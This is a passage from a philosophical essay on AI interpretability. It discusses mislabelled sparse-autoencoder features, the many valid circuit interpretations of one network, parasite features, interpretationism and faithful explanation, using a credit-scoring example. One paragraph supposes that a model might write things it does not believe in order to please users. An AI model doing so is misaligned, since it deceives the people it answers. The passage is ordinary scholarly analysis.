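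Researchers would have to find a state that depends on how the features are combined. They could then swap that state between the two conversations and see whether the chatbot now treated Lucie as the late payer, while everything else it said about her and her neighbour stayed the same. If it did, they would have found something much closer to the reason Lucie asked for, which was that *she* had paid late, rather than *late payment* alone.

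## Why an experiment can leave the content open

Suppose researchers swap one state between the chatbot's two conversations, and the chatbot now treats Lucie as the late payer. This would be good evidence that the state matters, but the researchers might still not know whether it is the vehicle, because other states might pass the same test. They might not know which property it represents, because the late payer may also be the person mentioned first in each conversation. And they might not know how the chatbot gets from the state to its answer, because two different procedures could produce the same result for every swap.

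We can be unsure about one of these and sure about the others. With the snow unit in the wolf classifier, we knew the vehicle and the procedure but not the property.

### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

A study by Ronge and colleagues includes a real case of doubt about the property. They used the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and ready-made sparse autoencoders that provide about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had labelled the features.

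Some of the labels were good. A feature in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee and related terms, was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it and asked the model to continue "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about coffee instead of margaritas.

A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it was also active on the word "coffin". It seems to respond to "coff", one of the pieces into which the model's text is split. The researchers then gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with a coffin, but when they turned the feature down, it wrote about a casket. Turning down a feature about coffee shouldn't have affected a funeral, and turning down one about coffins should have made the model avoid caskets too.

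The label was probably wrong because "coff" usually appears in "coffee", so the passages that o4-mini read may not have distinguished the two. Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labeled as being about Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". One labeled as being about exposure to hazards responded to the exposure of a photograph. Another, labeled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone.

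Ronge and colleagues think that the "coff" and "mor" features stand for strings of letters rather than concepts. That counts against the labels, but the features may still have content. States that track pieces of text could be useful in a model that writes piece by piece, perhaps especially in its last few layers. The researchers also chose their examples rather than taking a representative sample, so we know that bad labels are easy to find but not how common they are.

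Changing a feature can also give misleading results. When the researchers strengthened the only tennis feature in layer 16, the model's answer about its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer and didn't mention tennis. At twice that strength, the model wrote about tennis. Someone who had tried only the lower setting might have wrongly concluded that the feature had nothing to do with tennis.

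### How many coffee states there are

Llama 3.1 has many candidates for the state that represents coffee. More than 150 features have labels that mention coffee, and five of them are in layer 18. Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to suit each of those five labels, expecting each feature to respond most strongly to the phrases chosen for it. But on a rescaled measure, the phrases for the wine and coffee feature produced a total response of only 0.48 in that feature and 3.38 in one of the others. Three features in different layers had identical labels but were active on different words and affected the output differently.

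One reason is that larger autoencoders tend to split one feature into several. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, an autoencoder with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, an autoencoder with 4 million had two, and an autoencoder with 34 million had eleven. The language model was the same each time, so the number of San Francisco features depended on the researchers' choice of autoencoder.

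The features can still be real. One map can show San Francisco as a dot and another can show its streets, and both can be accurate. But anyone who claims that one particular feature is the vehicle needs a reason to prefer the autoencoder that produced it.

Joshi and colleagues describe a related problem. If a method finds one feature for speech and another for music, a different set of features, each a blend of the two, might rebuild the activations equally well. The penalty for using many features at once narrows the choice, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer.

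### Patterns that people don't see

We have words for coffee and coffins, but property S, the pattern that Cappelen and Dever's stop-sign detector responds to, may have no description that people could understand. *Adversarial examples* are a reason to take this possibility seriously. These are pictures with changes too slight for people to notice that still make a classifier give a different answer.

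In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that such changes can exploit real patterns in the data. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog until a classifier identified it as a cat, then label it "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures did fairly well on ordinary photographs. Since the labels looked wrong to people, the network must have learned from patterns in the alterations, and those patterns must also help to identify ordinary cats.

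This makes it harder to tell what a state is about. A unit that seems to respond to pointed ears may partly respond to a pattern invisible to people, and the photographs people choose as its best examples wouldn't reveal this.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has asked whether such patterns are real properties of things or artefacts. Lens flare, for example, is an artefact of how light passes through a camera. Nothing in the scene has its shape, but it can still help us work out where the sun was. A pattern might likewise go with the label "cat" only because of how people took and processed the photographs. A state that tracked this pattern could still have content, but the content would be about the photograph and would be a poor reason for thinking there was a cat. Success on more photographs from the same collection can't settle whether the pattern is an artefact, because they would contain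 the same artefacts.

### One small network and thousands of explanations

Even if we know what a network's inputs and outputs mean, we may not know how it gets from one to the other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of evidence rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

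The researchers looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else has been removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

An invented neuron shows how this can happen:

| Inputs | Activation | Counts as 1 if above 0.3 | Counts as 1 if above 0.7 |
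|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower cut-off, the neuron represents that at least one input is 1, and with the higher one, that both are. Either interpretation is allowed if the rest of the circuit can be interpreted to fit it.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started with two procedures for computing "exclusive or" and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as each procedure predicted. They found matches for both procedures, 159 in total.

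The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. But in a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Some of this variety is less worrying than it sounds. Several circuits may each be able to do a task, just as one kidney can often do the work of two. A circuit that works by itself also isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests should account for the parts left out of the circuit. However, "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1" are different contents, so if the neuron in the table helped to produce an answer, the reason for that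 answer differs between the two interpretations.

Choosing the simplest explanation might help, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a very different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. They also consider whether we need a single explanation at all. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions.

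That may be good enough for a bank that only wants to predict and correct SmartCredit's errors, but not for Lucie if one explanation of her score mentions late payments and another, which predicts scores equally well, doesn't.

### Matching any procedure to any network

To test whether a network follows a procedure, researchers need a *map* that specifies which activations correspond to each step. The simplest maps pick out single neurons. *Linear* maps use weighted sums of neurons, and *non-linear* maps can be much more complicated.

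Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow maps of any complexity, any procedure for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs could be listed one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
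3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the procedure.
5. The network does the task correctly.

They think these are reasonable for most networks that researchers study, though they accept that the second and third can fail.

A complicated map can work like a very long list, which helps explain why the theorem holds. Each input produces different activations, so the list can have a separate entry for each input. For any swap, the list can then supply activations that make the network give the answer the procedure predicts. The matching answers can therefore come from the list, even if the network never carried out the procedure's steps.

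The experiments suggest that the problem also arises where the theorem doesn't apply. In one task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed procedure tracks the order of the names to choose the right one. With complicated maps, language models matched this procedure in 100% of swaps even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. These models didn't meet the fifth assumption, and nobody would say that they had learned to keep track of who gave what to whom.

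But the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and researchers may not be able to find it. In another task, one proposed procedure matched the network in only about half the swaps, even with the complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues tried. More importantly, when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it did badly. A map that captured a real step in the model's procedure should have worked for the new names too.

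### Which maps to allow

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before large networks existed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that changes in one match changes in the other. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues develop this idea by asking what happens when we intervene, but they warn that allowing too many kinds of map may lead to too many claims about representation.

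In one of their examples, two devices each compare two pairs of symbols and output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Both devices store whether the first pair matches, but one also stores whether the second pair matches, while the other also stores the final answer. Any two of these three facts determine the third, so what one device stores can be translated perfectly into what the other stores.

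If we change only the stored fact about the first pair, the first device's output changes, but the second's doesn't, because it already has the answer stored. We can make the devices agree again by treating a change to *both* of the second device's stored facts as a single intervention. Whether the second device represents the second pair then depends on which changes we count as single interventions.

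Most researchers avoid arbitrary maps by allowing only linear ones. This is partly justified because neurons work with weighted sums, so a network can easily use information that a weighted sum can pick out. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and linear maps could miss that information. Also, if we assume that networks store information linearly, we can't use linear maps to find out whether they do.

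The training of one language model offers some further support. The complicated maps matched the model to the procedure for names almost perfectly throughout training, even before it could do the task. The linear maps matched it better as it improved. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but admit they can't give a formal reason why it should favour linear maps.

Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that writes ordinary English. Its value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output.

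Suppose another direction in the activations controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when its value is below 0 and "are" when it is above 0. The value is −0.5 for a singular subject. If we list the new neuron's value first and this direction's value second, the state for "the man" is (−1, −0.5) and the state for "the woman" is (1, −0.5). The model correctly writes "is" after both.

A linear map can treat the diagonal between the two directions as a single feature. The woman's state differs from the man's by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). If we swap only this part into the man's state, his state becomes (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The model never uses the gender neuron, but this result makes it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

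Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They report finding such features in real models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a feature must respond correctly to interventions to explain what a model does, but that this isn't enough, even with linear maps.

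We could detect the gender example by running the model normally, because it doesn't write "are" after "the woman". A parasite in SmartCredit might be harder to detect. Suppose SmartCredit's activations distinguish late payers, but its later layers ignore this and lower scores only for low income. If most late payers also have low incomes, a map could combine the two directions into a feature that seemed to be about late payments and predicted most scores correctly. To detect this, the bank would need to test SmartCredit on people who pay late but earn a lot, and on people who pay on time but earn little.

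A good reason to trust a map is that it still works on cases that played no part in choosing it, especially cases that separate properties that usually occur together. Geiger and colleagues also think questions about implementation are best studied through generalisation and prediction.

### What an intervention can distinguish

Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. In the same way, what researchers can learn about a network depends on what they can vary. If every cheerful text in their data is about holidays and every gloomy one is about work, they can't tell whether a state represents the mood or the topic.

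Better interventions don't remove this limit. Even if changing a group of neurons makes a model refuse more requests, those neurons may not represent refusal, because the change may have affected several things at once.

It can also be hard to know how far a result extends. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that some edits to what a model "knows" stop working when people rephrase the question. If an edit to a fact about Paris works for only one wording, it may have changed how the model responds to that wording rather than what it represents about Paris.

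A pilot study examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models. The wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might call something *the* circuit for a behaviour when its experiment showed only that changing that circuit affected the behaviour. The study judged the strength of claims partly from verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers may use loosely, so that figure isn't a count of false findings. But someone who wants to know whether a state is a contentful reason has to look at the experiment rather than rely on the verb.

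### When networks agree

Comparing many networks might help where studying one leaves so much open. A neuron's behaviour could be an accident of its network's random starting weights, but this is less likely if networks with different starting weights, designs and data have all developed similar behaviour. This is part of the appeal of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the view that large networks are converging on the structure of reality.

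Huh and colleagues supported the hypothesis by comparing how networks relate inputs to one another. For every pair of inputs, we measure how similar a network's states are, then do the same for another network. The networks agree if the pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. For example, both might give a similarity of 0.9 to a wolf in snow and a husky in snow, but only 0.2 to a wolf in snow and a wolf on grass.

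These two networks agree perfectly about the three photographs, but we can't tell from the numbers whether the first pair is similar because of the snow, the white pixels or the cold weather. This is why Landau and Keren object that agreement can't fix content. The measure compares relations among states, but the disjunction problem is about which things in the world those states represent.

Landau and Keren also point out that we could read the hypothesis more modestly, as the claim that networks develop similar statistical models of whatever produces their data. Networks could do this without discovering what the world is really like. The correction by Gröger and colleagues favours a modest reading too. Only local agreement remained after they applied it, which is why they call their view "Aristotelian".

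### Ignorance, or no fact to find

An experiment may leave a content open because we haven't found out enough yet, or because there is nothing more to find out. In the case of the coffee feature, we hadn't found out enough. Its label was wrong, and a sentence about a funeral helped to show this.

The neuron in the table is different, because we already know its activation for every input. We could still find out how later neurons use it, and if they treat 0.5 like 0.9 and unlike 0.1, we should probably choose the lower cut-off. But if both interpretations fit everything that the rest of the network does, we can't choose between them by experimenting further on the network. We might be able to choose by looking at the neuron's history, if training kept it because it detected one thing and not the other. Someone who thinks that history is irrelevant to content would have to accept that the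 neuron doesn't determinately represent either.

Philosophical disagreement can also leave the content open. Even though we stipulated everything about the snow unit, including its training, Neander's theory and Millikan's gave it different contents. If one of those theories is correct, there is a fact about the unit's content, but we can't discover it by looking more closely at the unit.

If experiments also leave the content of human words and thoughts open, it would be unfair to hold this against networks. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't settle which it means, because anyone who points at one of these also points at the other two.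 The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she would have to translate "the same as", and she could adjust that translation to fit any of the three.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, beyond what the speakers are disposed to say and do. The modular addition network is in a similar position, because 112 numerical readings all make its answers correct. If Quine was right about people, having contents that are open in this way isn't a special defect of networks.

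Many philosophers reject his conclusion, often because they think causes, history or the structure of thought can narrow down what people mean. People also separate one content from another in more ways than SmartCredit does, which gives us more ways to rule out a rival reading of what they mean. They chase rabbits, count them, cook them and correct children who call a hare a rabbit, while SmartCredit receives a list of numbers and returns a score.

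We have much better access to a network than to a brain. Geiger and colleagues begin by asking what would be left to explain about the mind if we could record and change any neural activity we liked. We can come close to this with networks, and the content can still be open. This suggests that a complete record of the brain wouldn't answer Quine either.

Lucie needs to know whether a state represents her late payments or her low income, and the bank can investigate that by testing the system on applicants who have one but not the other. She doesn't need an answer to Quine, because she should do the same thing before she applies again whether the state represents her late payments or brief stages in the life of someone who pays late.

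## Attributing reasons from behaviour instead of from internal structure

Probes, interchange interventions and sparse autoencoders all require access to a network's activations. People explain one another's actions without comparable access to one another's brains. If a neighbour asks Lucie why she closed her window, she can answer that the room was getting cold, and neither needs to know anything about her neurons.

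Cappelen and Dever end *Making AI Intelligible* by pointing out that humans have long explained and justified their decisions while knowing nothing about the computational structure of their brains. People therefore don't need that kind of knowledge to give reasons, and Cappelen and Dever find it very tempting to conclude that the knowledge is also irrelevant. If it is, researchers who study a network's calculations to find out why it turned someone down are looking in the wrong place.

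### From "unnecessary" to "irrelevant"

That conclusion doesn't follow from the fact about humans alone. For centuries, doctors recognised diabetes by a patient's thirst and weight loss, so a blood test isn't necessary for recognising it. The test is still relevant, because other illnesses cause the same symptoms.

Explanations that cite reasons can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a gentle man starts shouting at his family, who think he is angry about money. If a scan then shows a tumour pressing on his brain, they may decide that money had nothing to do with it. We can usually explain what someone does without a scan, but a scan can show that our explanation was wrong.

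We also start out knowing a great deal about people. We share their needs and often their language, we see them in many situations, and we can ask them questions. We know much less about SmartCredit, so it may be harder to attribute reasons to it without knowing its internal structure.

Cappelen and Dever also rely on their externalism, which implies that nobody can find a state's content by looking only at the computation. But this shows at most that looking at the computation isn't enough. The computation may still be relevant, just as a recording of a call in Portuguese is relevant to what the caller said, even if the listener knows no Portuguese.

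They also admit that their theory doesn't give Lucie a justification. It explains how SmartCredit's output can mean that she is high risk, but not what reasoning, if any, led to that output. To find such reasoning from behaviour, we would need a way to infer what a system believes and wants from what it does.

### Working out beliefs and meanings together

According to *interpretationism*, a system has the beliefs, desires and meanings that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this requires no particular internal states, only patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole.

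Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a speaker without knowing his language. Suppose the speaker looks out at the rain and says, "Es regnet." The interpreter could tell what he believes from what the sentence means, or guess the meaning from his belief, but she knows neither, so she has to work out both together. She can start by assuming that he is right about the weather in front of him, which suggests that the sentence means that it is raining.

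This assumption applies the *principle of charity*, which requires an interpreter to treat speakers as mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. Davidson recommended it because he thought people can be wrong about some things only if they are right about most. If all of someone's beliefs seemed wrong, we would have no grounds for saying what they were about. Charity still leaves room for mistakes. If the speaker says "Es regnet" when a garden sprinkler is spraying the window, the best interpretation is that the words still mean "It's raining" and that he falsely believes it is.

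In 1974, David Lewis allowed the interpreter to begin with all the physical facts about a person, including facts about the brain. Under his version of charity, the interpreter had to attribute beliefs that would be reasonable for someone with that person's experience, even if false, and desires that made sense of what the person did.

Daniel Dennett held that anything has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the *intentional stance*. This means asking what it ought to believe and want, and what it would then be rational to do. The intentional stance is the easier way to predict a chess opponent, whereas we can predict an alarm clock by taking the *design stance*, which relies on knowing what its makers designed it to do. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, applies this to language models. It argues that the design stance is enough for a hammer or an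 ordinary program, but that thinking about network layers hardly helps someone trying to get a useful answer out of a chatbot.

### Two interpretations of the same loans

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent built on a language model to decide on loans, and the agent approves salaried applicants but declines freelancers. We want to know what the agent believes about freelancers and how much it minds losing money.

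Let *p* be the probability it gives to repayment, and let *w* be how many times more a lost loan counts for it than a repaid one. It approves a loan if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*w*. Here are two invented interpretations:

- *Gloomy.* It believes that 60% of freelancers repay, and a lost loan counts twice as much as a repaid one.
- *Cautious.* It believes that 75% of freelancers repay, and a lost loan counts four times as much.

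On both interpretations, it believes that 95% of people with salaries repay. A guarantee that covers part of a loss reduces *w* in proportion. The table gives *p* first and (1 − *p*)*w* second:

| Application | Gloomy | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.95, 0.10: approve | 0.95, 0.20: approve |
| Freelancer | 0.60, 0.80: decline | 0.75, 1.00: decline |
| Freelancer, guarantee covers half | 0.60, 0.40: approve | 0.75, 0.50: approve |
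| Group in which half repay, guarantee covers 60% | 0.50, 0.40: approve | 0.50, 0.80: decline |

The first two rows fit what the agent has done so far. Offering guarantees to freelancers doesn't help us choose between the interpretations, because under both the agent approves freelancers once the guarantee covers more than a quarter of the loss. The last row helps because the bank has told the agent that exactly half of a certain group repay. We therefore know what the agent should believe and can use its decision to measure how much weight it gives to a loss.

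But this works only if the agent believes the bank. If the agent approves the loan, someone could keep the cautious interpretation by claiming that it ignored what the bank told it and thought 80% of the group would repay. That one decision doesn't rule out this claim, but the principle of charity counts against it, because the claim gives the agent an unreasonable belief only to save the interpretation.

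Charity can also mislead us. If the agent has read records showing that 75% of freelancers repay, charity leads us to favour the cautious interpretation before we have tried any new cases. But the agent may have misjudged freelancers, which is the kind of mistake the bank most needs to find. When the bank can run another case, it should do so rather than rely on charity.

### From answering a question to having a mind

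In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue from behaviour that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They start with what they regard as a simple observation, that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and correctly answers that it is Paris. They then rely on connections between mental states. Anything that understands a question in English knows what the words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it and so has beliefs. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals.

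They claim that behaviour is strong *evidence* of mental states, in people and in machines. Their argument doesn't depend on interpretationism, because they don't claim that mental states consist in behaviour.

One of their imagined opponents, Adam, agrees that Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that we find out what students know by testing them. If Adam accepts this for students but not for Claude, he needs to explain the difference.

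That is a good reply to someone who already accepts that Claude understood the question. A more determined sceptic will say that we observe only text that fits the question, and that "it understands" is already an interpretation. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. If so, the fact that nearly everyone describes ChatGPT as understanding them is weaker evidence than Cappelen and Dever suggest.

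Their argument also does little to help Lucie. SmartCredit doesn't answer questions, tell jokes or accept corrections, so the opening observation doesn't apply to it. Even for a chatbot, the argument supports the conclusion that the system has beliefs and goals, but doesn't show which of them led to a particular answer.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a network would tell us this either. Suppose researchers construct the image that most strongly activates a certain neuron. It looks like a dog's snout, so they say the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researchers called a snout. Similarly, if a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina fired whenever you thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

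This is a fair criticism of labels, as the coffee feature that responded to "coffin" showed. It is less convincing against experiments that change an internal state and predict the result. When researchers replaced a model's Texas features with California ones and got "Sacramento", they had evidence beyond the label. Cappelen and Dever allow that such data, combined with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about content.

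Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also want to start with behaviour. They argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to give the results researchers need. But an interpretation of behaviour can also be fragile if the behaviour changes whenever someone rephrases a question.

### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

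Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for belief and desire, rather than treating ChatGPT's understanding of us as something we observe. They look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, since nearly every theory requires some combination of the two. They find strong evidence of representations but think the evidence about action is inconclusive.

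A system could have internal states that represent the world without behaving in a way that justifies attributing reasons to it. Othello-GPT has states that track the board, but if its moves served no consistent aim, an interpretationist would have no basis for attributing desires to it. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so on their view it would have no beliefs either.

One worry is that language models can't do enough to count as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robotic arms, and that we wouldn't deny beliefs to a person who could act only by writing. They also discuss a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues that used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder if it had already played the proposer. This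 is suggestive, though a model might also behave this way by following patterns in what people have written about the game.

In the version they published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein add coding agents, which offer better evidence. These systems break a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to remove it. But its goals come from a user's instructions, and it may start each session with no memory of the last. Its training, the operator's instructions and the user's instructions may also conflict, with no clear order of priority.

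They consider instability the most serious threat. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as means to a single goal. One response is that each session produces a separate agent, so that one has the goal of winning at chess and another of writing a poem. We could then explain a chatbot's answer to Lucie by what it believed and wanted in that conversation, but we couldn't assume it would have the same reasons the next day.

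Another response is that a model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. On this view, its behaviour is more unified but harder to interpret, because its sentences are poor evidence of its beliefs. We could also explain almost any answer as an attempt to please somebody. To test the idea, we would need to say in advance what would please a particular user and find cases where another goal would lead to a different answer.

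Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for *representationalists*, who hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but they can examine the models' internal workings far more easily.

### A machine that looks everything up

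In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. An interpreter would attribute beliefs to it about the weather, politics and whatever else came up, but it only looks things up in a table. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

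Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation is 1,000 characters long, and only two characters would make sense at each point, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. That is about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the mere possibility of a machine like Block's doesn't weaken their evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. This reply works for them because they treat behaviour as evidence. It doesn't help an interpretationist who thinks that the right behaviour is all it takes to have beliefs. Such an interpretationist has to either accept that Block's machine has beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside a system.

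Some philosophers might accept it. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that a system with an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's could sustain a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever its internal structure. But even if he is right, if Lucie's score had come straight from a table, there would be no internal reason for her to find.

A real network may rely on memory for some answers and not for others, and behaviour can help us tell which. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers chose one of these moves and left every game that began with it out of a model's training data, and that the model did just as well on those games as on the rest. Since it had never received those games, it can't have been recalling them from memory.

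### Two routes to the same refusal

Two systems can also agree on every possible input and still differ in how they reach their answers. Imagine two short programs:

- *Program A* declines anyone who pays late. If the applicant pays on time, it checks their income and declines them if it is low. Otherwise it approves them.
- *Program B* does the same in the opposite order, checking income first and late payments second.

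Both programs decline everyone who pays late or has a low income, and approve everyone else. Lucie pays late and has a low income. Program A declines her because of her late payments without reading her income, while Program B declines her because of her income without reading her payment history. We can't find out which program the bank is using by looking at more of its loan decisions, because both programs give the same answer to every file.

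An interpretationist may say that the reason is the same in both cases, namely that Lucie had at least one of the two problems. That is enough for some purposes, since with either program she has to fix both problems to get a loan.

But suppose the second check is for nationality instead of income, and the law forbids the bank to use nationality. Both programs are unlawful, since each would decline some people for their nationality alone. Lucie may still want to know whether the bank declined *her* for that reason, which it did only if it used program B. She can find this out only from the order of the program's steps. Whether the difference should matter in court is a separate question.

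An interpretationist could also count those steps as behaviour, since reading an entry in a file is something the program does. This would be a reasonable extension of the theory, but it would require the interpreter to look inside the system.

### Choosing between identical stockings

Cappelen and Dever's closing argument assumes that people succeed in explaining themselves. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what influenced them. In one of their experiments, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people tended to choose the rightmost pair. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

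Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often resembled the guesses of outsiders who knew only the situation. This suggests that people sometimes explain their own actions the way they explain other people's, by looking for a plausible reason.

The experiment doesn't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. The shoppers had to choose among identical pairs, so none of them had a good reason to prefer one. Someone who takes an umbrella because it is raining is much better placed to say why. The researchers also discovered the influence of position by arranging the choice carefully and watching what people did, without examining anyone's neurons, which gives some support to the view that behaviour is enough for attributing reasons.

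The experiment does undermine the idea that an explanation must be right because it sounds reasonable and everyone accepts it. It illustrates Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it, because the people in it were wrong about which reasons they had acted for. The distinction also applies to a passage in *Going Whole Hog*, where Cappelen and Dever asked Claude what it wanted besides answering questions. Claude's list included understanding users, being helpful within ethical limits and correcting its mistakes. To find out whether Claude has these wants, we would have to see what it does when they conflict with something else.

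### Outside facts and inside facts

We can combine the two approaches by holding that facts outside a system determine what its states are about, and facts inside it determine which of those states produced a given output.

Suppose a judge receives two letters and then changes her mind. What the letters mean depends on the language they are in, so studying the paper and ink won't reveal it. But knowing the language doesn't show us which letter she read. Similarly, an entry in Lucie's file is about late payments because of how the bank collected it, while the order of program A's steps explains why that entry, rather than her income, led to the refusal.

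Davidson thought that interpretation reveals what people believe and mean. He also thought that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action, and that each mental event is a physical event. So someone can accept much of interpretationism about content and still think that the reason for an action depends on what caused it.

This position resolves Cappelen and Dever's apparent conflict with the researchers who study networks from the inside. The film company's accidental copy of SmartCredit shows why we can't tell what a network's states are about from an internal study alone. Programs A and B use the same two facts about Lucie but decline her for different reasons, so we can't tell from her file and the programs' decisions which reason operated. The position also explains what is right in the argument from human explanation. Behaviour is often good evidence of what happened inside,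 and when it is, we don't need to look inside.

The position doesn't tell us which outside facts determine content, so the unit in the wolf classifier could still be about snow or about wolves. Content may also depend partly on inside facts, because on Millikan's theory it depends partly on how later parts of the network use the state. Someone who agrees with Egan that content is only a useful gloss can accept everything the position says about causes and still deny that any state lowered Lucie's score because of what it represented.

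There may also be no separate internal state to find. Dennett described a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know when playing against the program, but no part of it contained that instruction. The tendency came from everything else the program did. SmartCredit's tendency to give late payers low scores might arise in the same way. An interpretationist could then tell Lucie that the system counts late payments against people, and that this is why she got 550. Someone who thinks a reason must be a particular state inside the system would say that this describes a pattern in SmartCredit's scores without identifying a reason for hers.

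## Whether the reasons given for an output are the ones that produced it

Someone will have to explain Lucie's score to her, whatever philosophers decide about patterns and internal states. A software tool could attribute a share of her lost points to each entry in her file, or the bank could write her an explanation. If the bank used a language model to make its decisions, the model could also give reasons for its own output.

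An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the output. It can sound sensible without being faithful. The shoppers who chose among identical stockings gave reasons for their choice, but none mentioned the position of the pair they chose.

### Dividing up the lost points

Suppose SmartCredit gives these scores to four people whose files are otherwise the same:

| | Income not low | Low income |
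|---|---|---|
| Pays on time | 700 | 660 |
| Pays late | 640 | 550 |

Lucie pays late and has a low income, so she gets 150 points fewer than someone with neither problem. It isn't obvious how much of that difference to attribute to each. She would have 110 more points if she had paid on time and 90 more if her income were higher, but those add up to 200. Someone who only pays late loses 60 points and someone who only has a low income loses 40, which adds up to only 100. The other 50 points are lost only when someone has both problems.

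*Shapley attribution* deals with this by adding the faults to a clean file one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one costs:

| Order | Cost of late payments | Cost of low income |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 700 − 640 = 60 | 640 − 550 = 90 |
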